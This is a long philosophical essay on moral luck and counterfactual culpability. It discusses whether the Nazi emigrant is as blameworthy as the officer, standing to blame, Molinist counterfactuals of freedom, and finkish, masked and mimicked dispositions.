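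Levy therefore looks for support outside the usual examples. If luck can affect how much blame people deserve, he argues, it is hard to deny that the rich deserve fortunes they owe to luck. Small advantages also tend to grow. About 40 per cent of professional hockey players were born in the first three months of the year, and only 10 per cent in the last three. Youth leagues use 1 January as their cut-off date, and the oldest children in each group do better and get more encouragement. Moral advantages seem to accumulate similarly, since the ability to resist temptation is correlated with social and economic status.

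Levy cannot see how someone could accept luck in blame but reject it in wealth. Hartman's condition that blame must depend on a free act or omission may distinguish some of the cases, since an heir's fortune does not depend on anything the heir did. A fortune from a lucky investment is harder to exclude this way, because the investor chose to invest.

### Does luck remove all blame?

Hill argues that some important acts do not depend on luck in Levy's sense. In Hill's example, Smith, who is alone and has a phone, finds a badly injured man and calls an ambulance. Nearly any morally competent person would call, so Smith's decision is neither fragile nor the product of unusual traits. Levy holds that someone deserves no praise for an act if enough other people would have done the same, but Hill rejects this inference.

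Levy's definition of luck causes a related problem for anyone who wants to excuse the officer because most people would have done the same. If most people would have served, the traits that led him to serve are common, so having them was not bad luck by that definition. Levy would have to appeal instead to the officer's circumstances, which were unusual compared with those of people in other countries but much less so compared with those of other Germans his age.

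Hill also denies that luck must remove responsibility entirely. Ginny gives generously to charity after noticing an advertisement, but she does not give in 30 per cent of the relevant nearby worlds. Neil gives the same amount, and would do so in 95 per cent of them. Neil may deserve more praise, but it does not follow that Ginny deserves none. Similarly, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen was lucky to be born with an exceptional memory, but he also spent years learning to play, and many of his opponents have exceptional memories too. Levy could reply that he is questioning our ordinary habits of giving credit. But he rests his own case on common intuitions, so he cannot easily dismiss the intuitions about Ginny and Carlsen.

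Levy has a separate argument, based on ignorance. He thinks we can blame people only if they believed they had alternatives and understood what was at stake, and that people seldom control their beliefs enough to be blamed for their ignorance. This would excuse a sincere Nazi. As Hill reports, Hartman objects that if this argument works, ignorance, not luck, excuses people, so the discussion of luck is unnecessary.

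### What sceptics keep

A sceptic does not have to treat the officer as though he had done nothing wrong. Bailey explains that on Levy's view nobody ever deserves to have their interests count for less than anyone else's when we weigh the consequences of how we treat them. A court could still imprison the officer to prevent further harm, but it would have to count his suffering against doing so, as it would anybody else's.

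Derk Pereboom, another prominent sceptic, keeps a good deal of ordinary morality. Nelkin notes that Pereboom thinks there could in principle be agents who cause their actions without being caused to do so, but that we are not such agents. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001) and later work, he argues that nobody deserves blame or punishment simply for having knowingly done wrong. He still holds that acts can be wrong and people can be cruel, and that we can confront wrongdoers to protect victims, help the wrongdoers change and repair relationships. In his view, sorrow can replace resentment, and regret can replace the belief that one deserves to suffer.

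Pereboom could therefore call the officer's acts atrocious and insist that he acknowledge them. The emigrant has no such acts to acknowledge and no victims to make amends to. So a sceptic can treat the two men very differently while denying that either deserves worse than the other.

### Rejecting the Control Principle

The argument can also run in reverse. Nobody controls all the results, circumstances, traits and causes their acts depend on. Yet some people are to blame for what they do. So blame does not require control over all these things, and the Control Principle, as Nagel uses it, is false. Nelkin attributes an argument of this kind to Michael Moore.

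Nagel rejects this reply. He says that the principle is more than a rough generalisation from a few easy cases, which harder cases could refute, because noticing a new way in which someone lacked control itself persuades us to withdraw our judgment. He compares this with scepticism about knowledge, which also seems to arise from ordinary standards.

We accept some kinds of lack of control as excuses much more readily than others. We excuse a woman who treads on our toes because she was pushed, but we do not stop blaming a Nazi officer when we remember that he did not cause the rise of the Nazis. Philosophers who think that responsibility is compatible with determinism can explain why. Some factors outside our control, such as a push, take away our ability to act on good reasons, while others, such as the rise of the Nazis, leave us that ability and merely give us a choice to make.

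Nagel objects that such accounts do not explain why the wider principle seemed right. Moore suggests that we confuse it with a narrower one. In moral contexts, he thinks, "luck" usually means something far from normal, such as a freak wind that deflects a bullet. A gunman who hits his target is not lucky in this sense just because no such wind blew. Accepting this explanation seems better than concluding that nobody has ever deserved blame for an atrocity. But his suggestion does not explain why so many people think Thomson's two judges are equally blameworthy, since it is not abnormal for a judge never to be offered a bribe.

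### Standing to blame

Someone who rejects scepticism may still feel uneasy about condemning the officer. Nelkin reports Gary Watson's suggestion that the thought "there but for the grace of God go I" might weaken our blaming attitudes. Roger Crisp discusses the same saying in *The Luck of Oskar Groening*, a post for the Uehiro Oxford Institute about a man who joined the SS in 1942 and counted money taken from prisoners at Auschwitz. Crisp thinks the saying usually asks for understanding and mercy, not a complete pardon. If Crisp would have done what Groening did, his character may be no better, but his actual conduct is still not as bad.

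Standing to blame is a person's entitlement to blame a particular wrongdoer for a particular wrong. Isserow (2022), in *Subjunctive Hypocrisy*, gives the example of Bernie, who eats the cheesecake his partner Betty bought for them both. Betty may resent him, but a neighbour who joins the argument may not, because it is none of his business. If Betty constantly steals Bernie's food, she lacks standing too, because her blame would be hypocritical. Bernie has done wrong in all these cases. Standing is also different from blaming someone in the right way. If Betty accuses Bernie on flimsy evidence, she is misusing an entitlement she has.

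Several philosophers, including Patrick Todd and Eduardo Rivera-López, think that people can lose the standing to blame others because of what they *would* do. Suppose Sam has never dropped litter but would do so in Sally's situation. On this view, he has no more right to blame her than a habitual litterer has, and the emigrant likewise has no right to blame the officer.

The argument for this depends on what is wrong with hypocrisy. Isserow accepts that hypocrites blame others for failing to live up to commitments they fail to live up to themselves. Someone who would have served in the camp is not firmly committed to the values the officer violated. Only luck has kept this hidden, and those who want to remove luck from morality say that luck should not give that person standing to blame the officer.

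Isserow grants that the emigrant lacks commitment but denies that he therefore loses his standing to blame. If the emigrant has never believed in Aryan superiority or felt any ill will towards Jews, and he becomes furious when he hears what is happening in Germany, his anger seems unobjectionable. It would be more worrying if he felt none.

The opposing view also implies that many ordinary people lack the standing to blame the Nazis if, as some psychological experiments suggest, they would fail a comparable test. It has the same implication for lesser wrongs, such as lying to avoid a quarrel. Adam Piovarchy accepts a conclusion of this kind about participants in obedience experiments, and Isserow admits that whether such a result is interesting or unacceptable may be a matter of taste. But the view would also mean that a camp survivor who happened to have an obedient temperament has no right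 to resent her guards, which is very hard to believe.

A different argument, from Rivera-López, is that blaming someone implies that you are morally better than they are. Isserow replies with the example of Carl and Cara, two environmentalists. Cara is more devoted, but one day she throws a cigarette end out of a car window. Carl can blame her while admitting that she is generally better than he is, and that she of all people should have known better.

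### Failings that have shown themselves

Isserow proposes that people lose standing only if they have actually shown a lack of commitment to the relevant values and still lack it. Planning the same wrong, dismissing other people's efforts to prevent it, or being indifferent to it is enough to show this. So an emigrant who never went near a camp but was indifferent to reports of persecution would have no standing to blame the officer. A person can regain standing by reforming.

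Two versions of a story about a school dance show when, on this view, someone loses the standing to blame. In one, Molly and Naomi each decide to humiliate an unpopular boy if he invites them. He asks Molly, and she humiliates him. Naomi cannot blame Molly, because Naomi had made the same decision. In the other version, Naomi never thinks about what she would do, but she would have humiliated him if he had asked her. Isserow thinks Naomi keeps her standing to blame Molly in this case, and that we are inclined to disagree only because we imagine that Naomi must already be a snob.

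Isserow also tests the proposal on the imagined case of Adam, who learns that his wife Amy has been unfaithful. He has never fantasised about an affair and has turned down a chance to have one. A stranger who can observe other possible worlds then tells him that in the nearest world where he faces temptation like Amy's, he gives in. Adam might become slightly more forgiving, but Isserow does not think he has lost his right to blame her.

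One could object that this is arbitrary. If hypocrisy is objectionable because it involves a lack of commitment, it should not matter whether the lack has ever shown. Isserow takes this objection seriously, and replies mainly that the proposal gives better answers about cases and leaves more of us able to blame serious wrongdoers. A further reason may be that an ordinary hypocrite makes an exception of himself by condemning in others what he has allowed himself to do, whereas Adam has made no such exception, even if he would under pressure.

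### A judge who doubts herself

Suppose the judge trying a man like Groening has always found it hard to defy her superiors and suspects that she would have counted the money too. May she condemn him?

"You would have done it too" may embarrass a particular accuser, but it is no defence, because what the accused did would be the same if the judge were replaced by a colleague who would certainly have refused. "Almost anyone would have done it", by contrast, does not depend on who is judging. It may show that refusing was extremely difficult, which can make a wrongdoer less guilty. But it does not automatically excuse him, since, as Isserow points out, wrongdoers are sometimes in the majority.

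A judge's verdict also differs from private reproach. Isserow takes blame to involve hostile feelings such as resentment and indignation, and allows that the neighbour, who has no standing to resent Bernie, may still think less of him. A judge can find that a man knowingly took part in murder, and sentence him, without expressing any indignation. So even if Todd and Rivera-López are right, her suspicion seems to give her a reason to withhold personal reproach, but not to acquit. On Isserow's view she may also be indignant, unless she has already shown the same failing, perhaps by carrying out cruel orders earlier in her career.

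Her suspicion might still rightly make her more lenient if it helps her see how hard it was to refuse. But that depends on why she thinks she would have served. If she would have served out of terror, and thinks most people would have been just as frightened, this is some evidence that the accused faced a very hard choice. If she would have served to get a promotion, she has learned something about herself, but it doesn't count in his favour.

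## Whether there are facts about what a person would have done

The judge who suspects that she would have counted the money at Auschwitz cannot check. There may be a truth about what she would have done that nobody can discover, or no truth at all. Robert Stalnaker illustrated the difference with two stories about a fair coin, which Hájek quotes in *Most Counterfactuals are False*. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss the coin, but somebody steals it before they see how it landed. They disagree, each sure he knows, and one of them must be right. In the second, somebody steals the coin before anybody tosses it, and they argue about how it *would* have landed. Stalnaker says that neither is right here unless some further fact settles the matter.

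On the counterfactual view, the emigrant is as guilty as the officer because he would freely have served. But if his choice is like a coin toss that never took place, it is not true that he would have served, and the view gives no basis for judging him guilty.

### Saul at Keilah

This question is much older than the debate about moral luck. *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil* (Adams 1977) traces it to a quarrel between Jesuits and Dominicans in the 1580s. Both wanted to explain how God can govern history if people act freely. The Dominicans seemed to think that God causes human actions. Luis de Molina, a Jesuit, held that God instead arranges people's circumstances, knowing what each person would freely do in them. Molina called this "middle knowledge" because he placed it between God's knowledge of necessary truths and God's knowledge of his own will and its effects. Philosophers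 now call the theory Molinism, and they use the term "counterfactual of freedom" for a statement that a person would freely do a particular act in particular circumstances.

The Jesuits' favourite evidence was a story in the First Book of Samuel. David is in the city of Keilah and hears that King Saul plans to besiege it. He asks God whether Saul will come and whether the townspeople will hand him over to Saul, and God answers yes to both. David leaves, so there is no siege and no betrayal. The Jesuits inferred that God knew what Saul and the townspeople would freely have done if David had stayed.

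Adams doubts that there was any truth about what Saul would have done for God to know. A prediction can be true because the predicted event happens, but this siege never happened. Logic did not require Saul to attack, and if earlier causes would have made him attack, he would not have been free in the sense that the Jesuits intended. Saul meant to attack, but people change their minds and act out of character, so his character and intentions support only the claim that he would *probably* have besieged the city. This was reason enough for David to leave, but Molina's God was supposed to know what Saul definitely would have done. Philosophers call this the grounding objection. It holds that counterfactuals of freedom are not true because nothing makes them true.

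Molina answered that God's intellect is perfect enough to know with certainty what is in itself uncertain. Francisco Suárez, another Jesuit, replied that not even God can understand more about a thing than there is to understand. Suárez thought that each possible person has the property of being someone who would freely do a certain act in a certain situation, and that nothing further explains why. Adams concedes that it is hard to refute somebody who claims to grasp such a property, but does not think he grasps it himself.

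### Curley Smith's other bribe

Adams credits the philosopher Alvin Plantinga with reinventing middle knowledge in the 1970s. Plantinga was arguing that the existence of evil is compatible with God's existence. His example is Curley Smith, a mayor of Boston who has taken a bribe of $35,000. Plantinga (1981), in *Tooley and Evil*, finds it plausible that Curley either would have taken $20,000 for the same favour or would not have. If he would have, even an omnipotent God could not have made that offer, kept everything else in God's control the same, and had Curley freely refuse. So there are possible worlds that God could not have brought about, and they may include all the worlds in which free people never do wrong.

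Plantinga also thinks that Curley would clearly have accepted $36,000. Adams agrees, but says this is because Curley did accept a bribe, and a slightly larger offer would not have made him less likely to accept. Saul never besieged Keilah, so nothing similar can make it true that he would have. Thomson's two judges differ in the same way. We can confidently say that Judge Actual would have taken a slightly larger bribe because he did take one, but Judge Counterfactual never took a bribe.

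Plantinga replied to Adams in 1985, in a passage that Guleserian (2008) quotes in *Ontological Determination and the Grounding Objection to Counterfactuals of Freedom*. He doubted that every truth needs something to make it true. But if every truth does, he said, then the statement that I freely did something yesterday is true just because I did it. In the same way, the statement about Curley is true just because he "is such that" he would have taken the bribe.

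The two answers are not equally good, because somebody could have watched what I did yesterday, whereas Adams doubts that there is any fact about what Curley would have done. Guleserian argues that the reply defeats its own purpose. If Curley has the property of being such that he would take the bribe, this property and the offer together settle that he takes it, so he is not free to refuse. A Molinist could answer that if Curley had been going to refuse, he would have had a different property.

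Peels uses the same words, blaming Karl for *being such that* he would betray someone. Unless a trait such as callousness makes this true of Karl, he did not choose this property and could not detect it, and it is hard to see why it should count against him. Hartman points out that Zimmerman cannot appeal to character here, because he holds that people are not responsible for their characters.

### The judge and the envelope

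Suppose a litigant stood outside the door of a judge, Ruth, with an envelope of money, but lost his nerve and went home without her knowing. Would she have taken the money if he had knocked?

Most philosophers approach such questions with a method that Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970. Hájek argues in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* that it has structural problems. To work out what Ruth would have done if the litigant had knocked, we consider the possible worlds most similar to ours in which that happens, and see what she does in them. But not every similarity should count. Adams suspects that the world most like ours in which David stays in Keilah is one where Saul leaves him alone, because history then continues much as it did, yet nobody would conclude that Saul would really have left him alone. The method is more plausible if we look for worlds that share our laws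 of nature and our history up to the moment of choice.

Now suppose that nothing determines what Ruth chooses. In some of these worlds she takes the envelope and in others she refuses it. All of them match ours equally well until she decides, so none is closer than the rest. Lewis counts "Ruth would have taken it" as true only if she takes it in all the closest worlds, so it is false. "Ruth would have refused it" is false for the same reason, and we can say only that she might have done either.

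Stalnaker evaluates the statement at a single closest world. Since several worlds tie for closest, nothing settles which one to use. In each of them Ruth either takes the money or refuses it, so it is true that she would have done one or the other, but indeterminate which.

If Lewis is right, Ruth does not share the guilt of a judge who took a bribe, because it is false that she would have taken one. If Stalnaker is right, the counterfactual view implies that it is indeterminate whether she shares it.

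Perhaps Ruth is greedy, and a world in which she acts greedily is closer to ours than one in which she does not. Adams replies that we are confident that people might have acted out of character, and that we should give up the method of comparing worlds by closeness sooner than let similarity of character override this. Plantinga points out that Lewis's logic does not guarantee that either statement about Curley is true, but does not show that both are false. That is correct, but if the closest worlds are tied, Lewis's account does make both false. *The Subjunctive Conditional Law of Excluded Middle* concedes that if Curley's choice is free, the world in which he takes the bribe is plausibly exactly as close as the one in which he refuses. A believer in such truths therefore needs another account.

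Hartman argues that if no counterfactual of freedom were true, opponents of moral luck could no longer raise Ruth's guilt to match the bribe-taker's and would have to lower the bribe-taker's to match hers. Doing the same for every kind of luck would lead back to Nagel's sceptical conclusion, which Zimmerman proposed the counterfactual view partly to avoid.

### Are most counterfactuals false?

Hájek thinks the problem extends far beyond free choices. If it is a matter of chance how a coin lands, then "if I tossed this coin, it would land heads" is false, even if the chance of tails is only one in a million. He sums this up as "chanciness undermines wouldiness". According to quantum mechanics, chance is everywhere, so whenever I jump, there is a minute chance that I will not come down. It is therefore false that I would come down if I jumped.

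Hájek argues that a high chance of an outcome is not enough to make it true that the outcome *would* happen. Suppose a coin has a 0.999999 chance of landing heads, and suppose that chance is high enough. Then in a series of 100 million tosses, the first would land heads, the second would land heads, and so on to the last, so the coin would never land tails. But we should expect about 100 tails in such a series, and the chance of getting none is roughly 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. By the same rule, the coin would land tails at least once, which contradicts the first conclusion. Setting the threshold higher does not help, because a longer series brings the contradiction back.

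Hájek thinks that claims like "I would come down" are false but still perfectly reasonable to assert.

Leitgeb's (2012) account in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A* would count many of these statements as true, because it allows a counterfactual to be true despite some exceptions, as long as they are not too widespread. On such an account, it can be true that I would come down if I jumped. Anyone who relies on high chances still has to explain what goes wrong with the 100 million tosses, either by denying that a high chance is always enough to make a counterfactual true or by refusing to combine the separate claims about each toss.

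A defender of Zimmerman could say that "Ruth would have taken the money" is in no worse a position than "I would come down". That would be a good reply if Ruth were about as likely to refuse as I am to float away. Some human choices may be nearly as predictable. Adams admits he is perplexed by a butcher who has beef to sell and no reason to refuse a customer. If I had asked him for a pound of beef, he would surely have sold it to me, although we think of him as free. Adams suggests that either there was a tiny chance he would refuse or his character and desires would have caused him to sell it, but he is not altogether happy with either answer. People who are offered bribes or ordered to do terrible things, however, usually have strong reasons on both sides, so we can rarely be as sure what they would do as we are about the butcher.

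### Ninety-nine per cent as guilty

Zimmerman recognizes that there might be no truths about what people would freely do, but thinks truths about what they would *probably* do would be enough. He returns to George, who killed his target, and Georg, who never got to fire. Suppose there is a 0.99 probability that Georg would freely have killed Henrik. Zimmerman concludes that either Georg is 99 per cent as responsible as George, or there is a 99 per cent chance that he is just as responsible. He leans towards the second.

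Hanna replies that "probably" can go in two places:

- It is probably the case that Georg would have killed Henrik.
- Georg would probably have killed Henrik.

In the first sentence, "probably" applies to the whole counterfactual and gives it a high chance of being true. But if such counterfactuals cannot be true, that chance is zero, so the sentence does not help Zimmerman. The second sentence avoids the problem because it states only how likely the killing would have been if Georg had been able to shoot.

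Suárez thought that anyone who says Saul would probably have besieged Keilah is saying it is probably true that he would have, and so accepts, with some hesitation, that it is true. Adams answered that the sentence describes how strongly Saul's character and intentions would have inclined him to attack, and that he could have been so inclined even if there is no truth about what he would have done.

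Hanna argues that neither of Zimmerman's conclusions follows from the claim that Georg would probably have killed Henrik. Georg might not have shot even if the truck had not been there, whereas George actually chose to shoot. The difference between them is therefore not due only to factors beyond their control, so the comparative Control Principle does not require us to blame them equally. It follows only that Georg would probably have *become* as responsible as George, which someone who believes in moral luck can accept.

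Hanna also argues against the idea that Georg is 99 per cent as responsible as a murderer. Suppose the truck drives away, giving Georg a clear shot, and he freely decides not to take it. It is still true that he would probably have shot Henrik in those circumstances, just as a coin that lands tails may have been very likely to land heads. So if the probability alone makes him 99 per cent as responsible, he remains so after sparing Henrik. Hartman tells a similar story about Owen, who plots to kill a rival and then freely chooses not to. Owen deserves some blame for plotting, but most of the blame for an attempted murder is for the attempt itself, which he never made.

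Zimmerman could answer that the probability counts only if the person never gets to decide. Hanna objects that Georg would then be 99 per cent as culpable as George until the truck moved, and would clear himself simply by not shooting. This is even stranger when the probability is low, since a man with a 5 per cent chance of betraying his neighbour would be 5 per cent as guilty as a traitor until he had the chance and did not take it.

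Even if we accept these results, the fallback does not remove luck. George is fully responsible because he fired, while Georg is 99 per cent as responsible because a truck got in the way. The gap is small only because the example makes Georg so determined. If the emigrant had been 60 per cent likely to serve, luck would have reduced his guilt by two fifths. Some philosophers who think that free acts must be undetermined, such as Lara Buchak, deny that free acts have objective probabilities.

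### If everything is determined

This difficulty would not arise if earlier events and the laws of nature determined all human choices. If the litigant had knocked, the state of the world at that moment would have led to only one decision by Ruth. She would make that decision in all the closest worlds that match in every relevant detail, and the laws together with her circumstances would make it true that she would have decided that way.

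A question about what someone would have done would have a single answer only if it were detailed enough. The emigrant could have stayed in Germany in many different ways. He might have served if a friend had recruited him in 1934, but refused if a stranger had approached him in 1938. Zimmerman can deal with this by asking what the emigrant would have done in exactly the officer's circumstances. Peels counts only what could easily have happened, so he would have to consider many ways of staying that lead to different answers.

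Determinism also helps the counterfactual view only if compatibilism is true, meaning that people can be free and blameworthy even when earlier events determine what they do. Zimmerman says that his view is consistent with compatibilism, but Hartman argues that compatibilism brings back the luck Zimmerman wanted to remove. Nobody controls the distant past or the laws of nature, so if they determine what the officer does and he is still to blame for it, factors beyond his control have affected how much blame he deserves.

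A compatibilist might accept luck of this kind but still insist that luck in circumstances must not affect blame. Hartman finds this hard to justify. The chain of causes that made the officer give an order also put him in the camp and gave him his temperament. These causes guarantee his choice, whereas circumstances only influence it. If a person can be blamed for a choice that was guaranteed, luck that only influences a choice should be compatible with blame too.

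Peels could answer that luck requires more than lack of control, and that an event that had to happen is not lucky. Other compatibilists would repeat that the rise of the Nazis, unlike a push, left the officer able to act on good reasons. Their reply supports blaming him, but it gives no reason to judge him and the emigrant equally guilty.

Even if free choices are usually undetermined, there may sometimes be facts about what a person would freely have done. Robert Kane argues that a person can act freely even when character settles what they do, if they formed that character through earlier undetermined choices. Suppose Ruth made such choices over the years and became so corrupt that she could no longer turn down a bribe. Then her character makes it true that she would have taken the envelope, and she would have taken it freely in Kane's sense.

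Hartman thinks that Peels, and Enoch and Marmor, could use this idea, but that Zimmerman could not, because of his view of character. The idea would not remove all circumstantial luck. It does not settle what people would have done if their characters leave the choice open, and circumstances influence which characters people form. It also does not settle what the timid Georg would have done if he had been bold, because he never made the choices that would have formed a bold character.

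### What each view needs

Zimmerman's view depends most on there being facts about what people would have done. It requires definite truths about how they would act in an enormous number of circumstances, including some in which they have different temperaments. Peels's view requires fewer, since he considers only nearby possibilities, but it still requires them for people whose characters do not settle what they would do.

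The actual-conduct view does not need facts about what a person would have done. Hanna is inclined to think that there are no such facts, but does not base the case against the counterfactual view on this. Hartman supposes that Charles would gamble away the family's savings in order to draw out what his opponents' view implies, and his own view would be unharmed if the supposition were false. Hartman also sees a practical advantage in not needing such facts. A person who blames the officer for what he did could continue to do so even if someone conclusively proved that nobody *would* freely have done anything in circumstances that never arose.

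Those who give some weight to what people would have done are in between. Sorensen could replace what people would do in nearby situations with what they would probably do, since his weights are already rough. Hanna's objections to the 99 per cent argument are less damaging to Sorensen, who never claimed that luck makes no difference. The argument that we may not blame others for what we would do ourselves is more vulnerable. If there is no truth about how Adam would respond to Amy's temptation, the stranger who sees other possible worlds cannot tell him anything definite.

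The character view also assumes less than Zimmerman's about what people would have done. Richards speaks of conduct as evidence of what a person would do, but he could say "would probably do" without giving up his main claim, and Adams agrees that a person's character can support such statements. The character view does require that Ruth be greedy or honest now, even if nobody has ever offered her money.

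## When a disposition exists but does not show

If Ruth is greedy, she is greedy even when nobody is offering her money. The character view needs to explain what this means, and the obvious way is to treat the trait as a counterfactual. On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a trigger if and only if it would respond that way if the trigger occurred. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and Ruth is greedy if she would take money when offered it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among the supporters of this analysis.

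If the analysis were right, the character view would depend on the same facts as the counterfactual view. If there were no truth about what Ruth would have done, there would be no truth about whether she was greedy. But many philosophers now reject the analysis, because a thing can apparently have a disposition when the matching counterfactual is false, and lack it when the counterfactual is true.

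### Wires, packing and poison

C. B. Martin's example is the electro-fink, a device attached to a wire. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin's wire is dead, but the device detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live at that moment, so it would conduct if touched. The device can also run in reverse, making a live wire go dead whenever a conductor approaches, so the wire would not conduct even though it is live now. Philosophers call a disposition finkish if its own trigger would remove it before it could show.

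Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, addresses the objection that the device must either work instantly, which is unrealistic, or let some current through first. He replies that many responses take time. An ordinary fast circuit-breaker lets a little current flow but cuts it off before anyone gets a fatal shock. The wire is disposed to electrocute people, but with the breaker attached it would not electrocute anybody.

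Mark Johnston's example is a fragile glass inside protective packing. The packing would stop a blow from breaking the glass but leaves it just as fragile, whereas a fink would make it less fragile. Alexander Bird makes the same point with a poison, which is still disposed to kill even though somebody who swallows a lethal dose may survive by taking the antidote in time. Such dispositions are masked. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, adds that bubble wrap masks a glass's fragility even if nobody ever drops the glass, and that a mask may lower the chance of breaking without eliminating it.

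A mimic produces the response without the disposition. In a story that Lewis credits to Daniel Nolan, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and the Hater of Styrofoam, who cannot bear the sound, tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it does not seem fragile.

Sungho Choi defends the simple analysis by denying that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. It is disposed only to break when struck *without packing*, and it would break if struck that way. Lewis's main argument against this kind of defence concerns a sorcerer who is fond of one fragile glass and will cast a spell to toughen it if anything strikes it. The sorcerer has not changed the glass yet, so it is an exact duplicate of the others from the same production line. They are fragile, and Lewis concludes that it is too, because a thing's dispositions depend on what it is like in itself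 (and perhaps on the laws of nature). He also gives the example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist. Anyone who bothers Willie will come to grief because he has a very big brother, but we do not want to say that Willie himself has a dangerous disposition.

### Lewis's repair

Lewis keeps a counterfactual in the analysis but ties it to a property of the thing, which he calls the causal basis of the disposition. In a glass this might be its molecular structure. On his analysis, a thing is disposed to give response R to trigger S if and only if it now has some property B that meets these conditions:

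- B is intrinsic to the thing, meaning that it concerns only what the thing is like in itself.
- If S occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, the thing would give response R.
- S and the thing's having B would together cause R.
- They would be a complete cause, as far as the thing's own intrinsic properties are concerned.

The requirement that B be intrinsic deals with the case of Willie, whose safety depends on a property of his brother. The supposition that the thing keeps B deals with finks. The sorcerer's glass is fragile because it would break if it kept its structure when struck. Without the causal condition, an irrelevant property such as colour could serve as B, and a tough glass that would become fragile when struck could count as fragile already.

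The last condition covers a glass that has only some of the properties it needs to be fragile. Suppose it has B but lacks a second property, B′, and would break only if it had both. If a blow would give it B′, the glass would break, and B would be one of the causes. But the glass is not fragile now, because B alone is not enough.

Lewis's analysis still fails when a disposition is masked. Packed glass would keep its molecular structure and survive if struck, so the analysis wrongly implies that it is not disposed to break. Lewis replies that we should describe the trigger more carefully. For example, a poison is disposed to cause death when swallowed without the antidote. He suggests that calling the disposition masked may be just another way to describe the same case. But the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this reply conflicts with his argument about the sorcerer. An unpacked duplicate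 of the packed glass is disposed to break when struck, so by Lewis's own principle the packed one must be too.

Lewis says something similar about mimics. To be fragile, a thing must be disposed to break by a certain direct and standard process, and the Hater's intervention is not part of that process. Lethality does not require such a direct process, since we call HIV lethal even though it kills people by leaving them defenceless against other infections. Busck Gundersen (2017) examined several strategies for defending Lewis's analysis against masks and mimics, and concluded that some fail and the others threaten to make Lewis's amendments unnecessary.

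### Counting the cases

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose a different approach in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008). On their view, a thing is disposed to respond to a trigger in a certain way if it would respond that way in a suitable proportion of the specific situations in which the trigger could occur. A packed glass is still fragile because it would break in many of the situations in which it could be struck. Context helps determine what proportion is suitable.

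They support this with the example of a sturdy concrete block that has one weak spot and breaks if it lands on a particular corner at exactly the right angle and force. One such case does not make the block fragile, just as one lucky survival would not make a crystal glass tough. Counting cases also explains how one thing can be *more* fragile than another. A single counterfactual can't easily explain this because it does not come in degrees.

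We can compare Ruth with a colleague, Otto, by imagining 100 variants of an offered bribe, which combine ten sizes of bribe with ten levels of risk, both numbered from 1 to 10. Ruth takes the money whenever the size is greater than the risk. Otto takes it only if the size exceeds the risk by at least 7.

| Variants considered | Ruth takes the bribe | Otto takes the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 45 | 6 |
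| The 30 with the lowest risk (1 to 3) | 24 | 6 |
| The 30 with the highest risk (8 to 10) | 3 | 0 |

Ruth is more corruptible than Otto wherever we set the threshold, but a single offer might not reveal this. Both would take the largest bribe at the lowest risk, and both would refuse a bribe of size 5 at a risk of 6. The six cases in which Otto would accept are like the block's weak spot. If six are too few to count, he is not corrupt, even though he would accept some offers. The character view can therefore give a more precise answer to George Sher's worry that all of us would do something terrible under some circumstances.

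Whether Ruth counts as corrupt depends on how we set up the comparison. She takes the bribe in 80 per cent of the safest cases but only 10 per cent of the riskiest. The table also gives every variant equal weight, which nothing in the example justifies. There are in fact infinitely many variants, and the Stanford Encyclopedia doubts that anyone has a non-arbitrary way to compare the sizes of such sets. The threshold for having a trait may also depend on the trait. An irascible man need not lose his temper every time somebody provokes him, but a man who would kill in 6 out of 100 quarrels is certainly murderous.

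Counting cases also helps if free choices are undetermined. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, imagines an object that has a 99 per cent chance of breaking however one drops it. On the usual theory of counterfactuals, there may be no way of dropping it in which it definitely *would* break, so counting such ways gives zero. Vetter proposes counting possible worlds instead. The object breaks in about 99 per cent of the worlds in which somebody drops it, so it is fragile. Similarly, Ruth could be greedy even if there were no truth about whether she would have taken the litigant's envelope, provided she accepts such offers in enough of the possible worlds in which she receives them.

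### Four harmless lives

People who have never done harm can have very different dispositions. Suppose four men, Konrad, Emil, Franz and Hugo, all die without ever having beaten a prisoner.

Konrad would have enjoyed having a prisoner in his power, but he ran a stationery shop and never had one. His disposition was never triggered, like the fragility of a glass that stays in its cupboard. Thomson's untempted judge is another example.

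Emil was a prison guard with the same taste for beating prisoners, but another officer was always in the room. If he raised his fist and his colleague caught his arm, his disposition was masked. He still tried to do wrong, so even those who judge people only by their conduct can blame him. If he merely saw his colleague and kept still, whether his disposition was masked depends on how we describe its trigger. We could say that he was disposed to beat prisoners in his power and that supervision masked this. Or we could say that he was disposed to beat prisoners when nobody was watching, in which case the trigger never came. His character is equally bad on either description. Glaucon's ring of invisibility removes the restraint on such people by letting them act unseen.

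Franz also liked the idea of hurting people, but he had never seen anyone truly afraid of him. The first frightened prisoner would have shocked him so much that he lost the taste for it at once, which makes his cruelty finkish. On the character view, he was a cruel man who deserved blame for it. On Zimmerman's view, his cruelty does not count against him here, because he would not have beaten anyone in that situation. But if he would have felt horror only after the first blow, he would have beaten a prisoner, and his cruelty would count against him on Zimmerman's view too.

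Hugo was a guard who treated prisoners gently for thirty years because the governor paid a bonus for good reports. His conduct mimicked kindness, as the conduct of Anton, the shopkeeper who cares only about profit, mimics honesty. Lewis's remark about standard processes applies here, because being kind means being disposed to treat people gently out of concern for them, and Hugo did it for the bonus. But it doesn't follow that he was cruel. Without the bonus he might have beaten his prisoners or just ignored them, and thirty years of good reports don't show what he would have done.

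### Which of these was the emigrant?

Many discussions of Nagel's emigrant treat him like Konrad, as someone who already had whatever made the officer serve but never had the occasion to show it. That description fits less well if he was merely a conscientious clerk in 1930 who deferred to authority but felt no contempt for Jews and had no taste for power. Years of propaganda, promotions and frightened neighbours would have given him that contempt and that taste for power.

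On this version he resembled the dead wire in Martin's original example. He would have served in the camp if he had stayed, but he did not yet have the disposition to do so in 1930. Living under the regime would have created it. He also resembled the glass that has B but not B′, because deference alone would not have made him a camp officer. He was therefore not already disposed to become one on Lewis's analysis. On the counterfactual view, both this man and Konrad deserve condemnation, whereas on the character view he can be blamed only for his deference.

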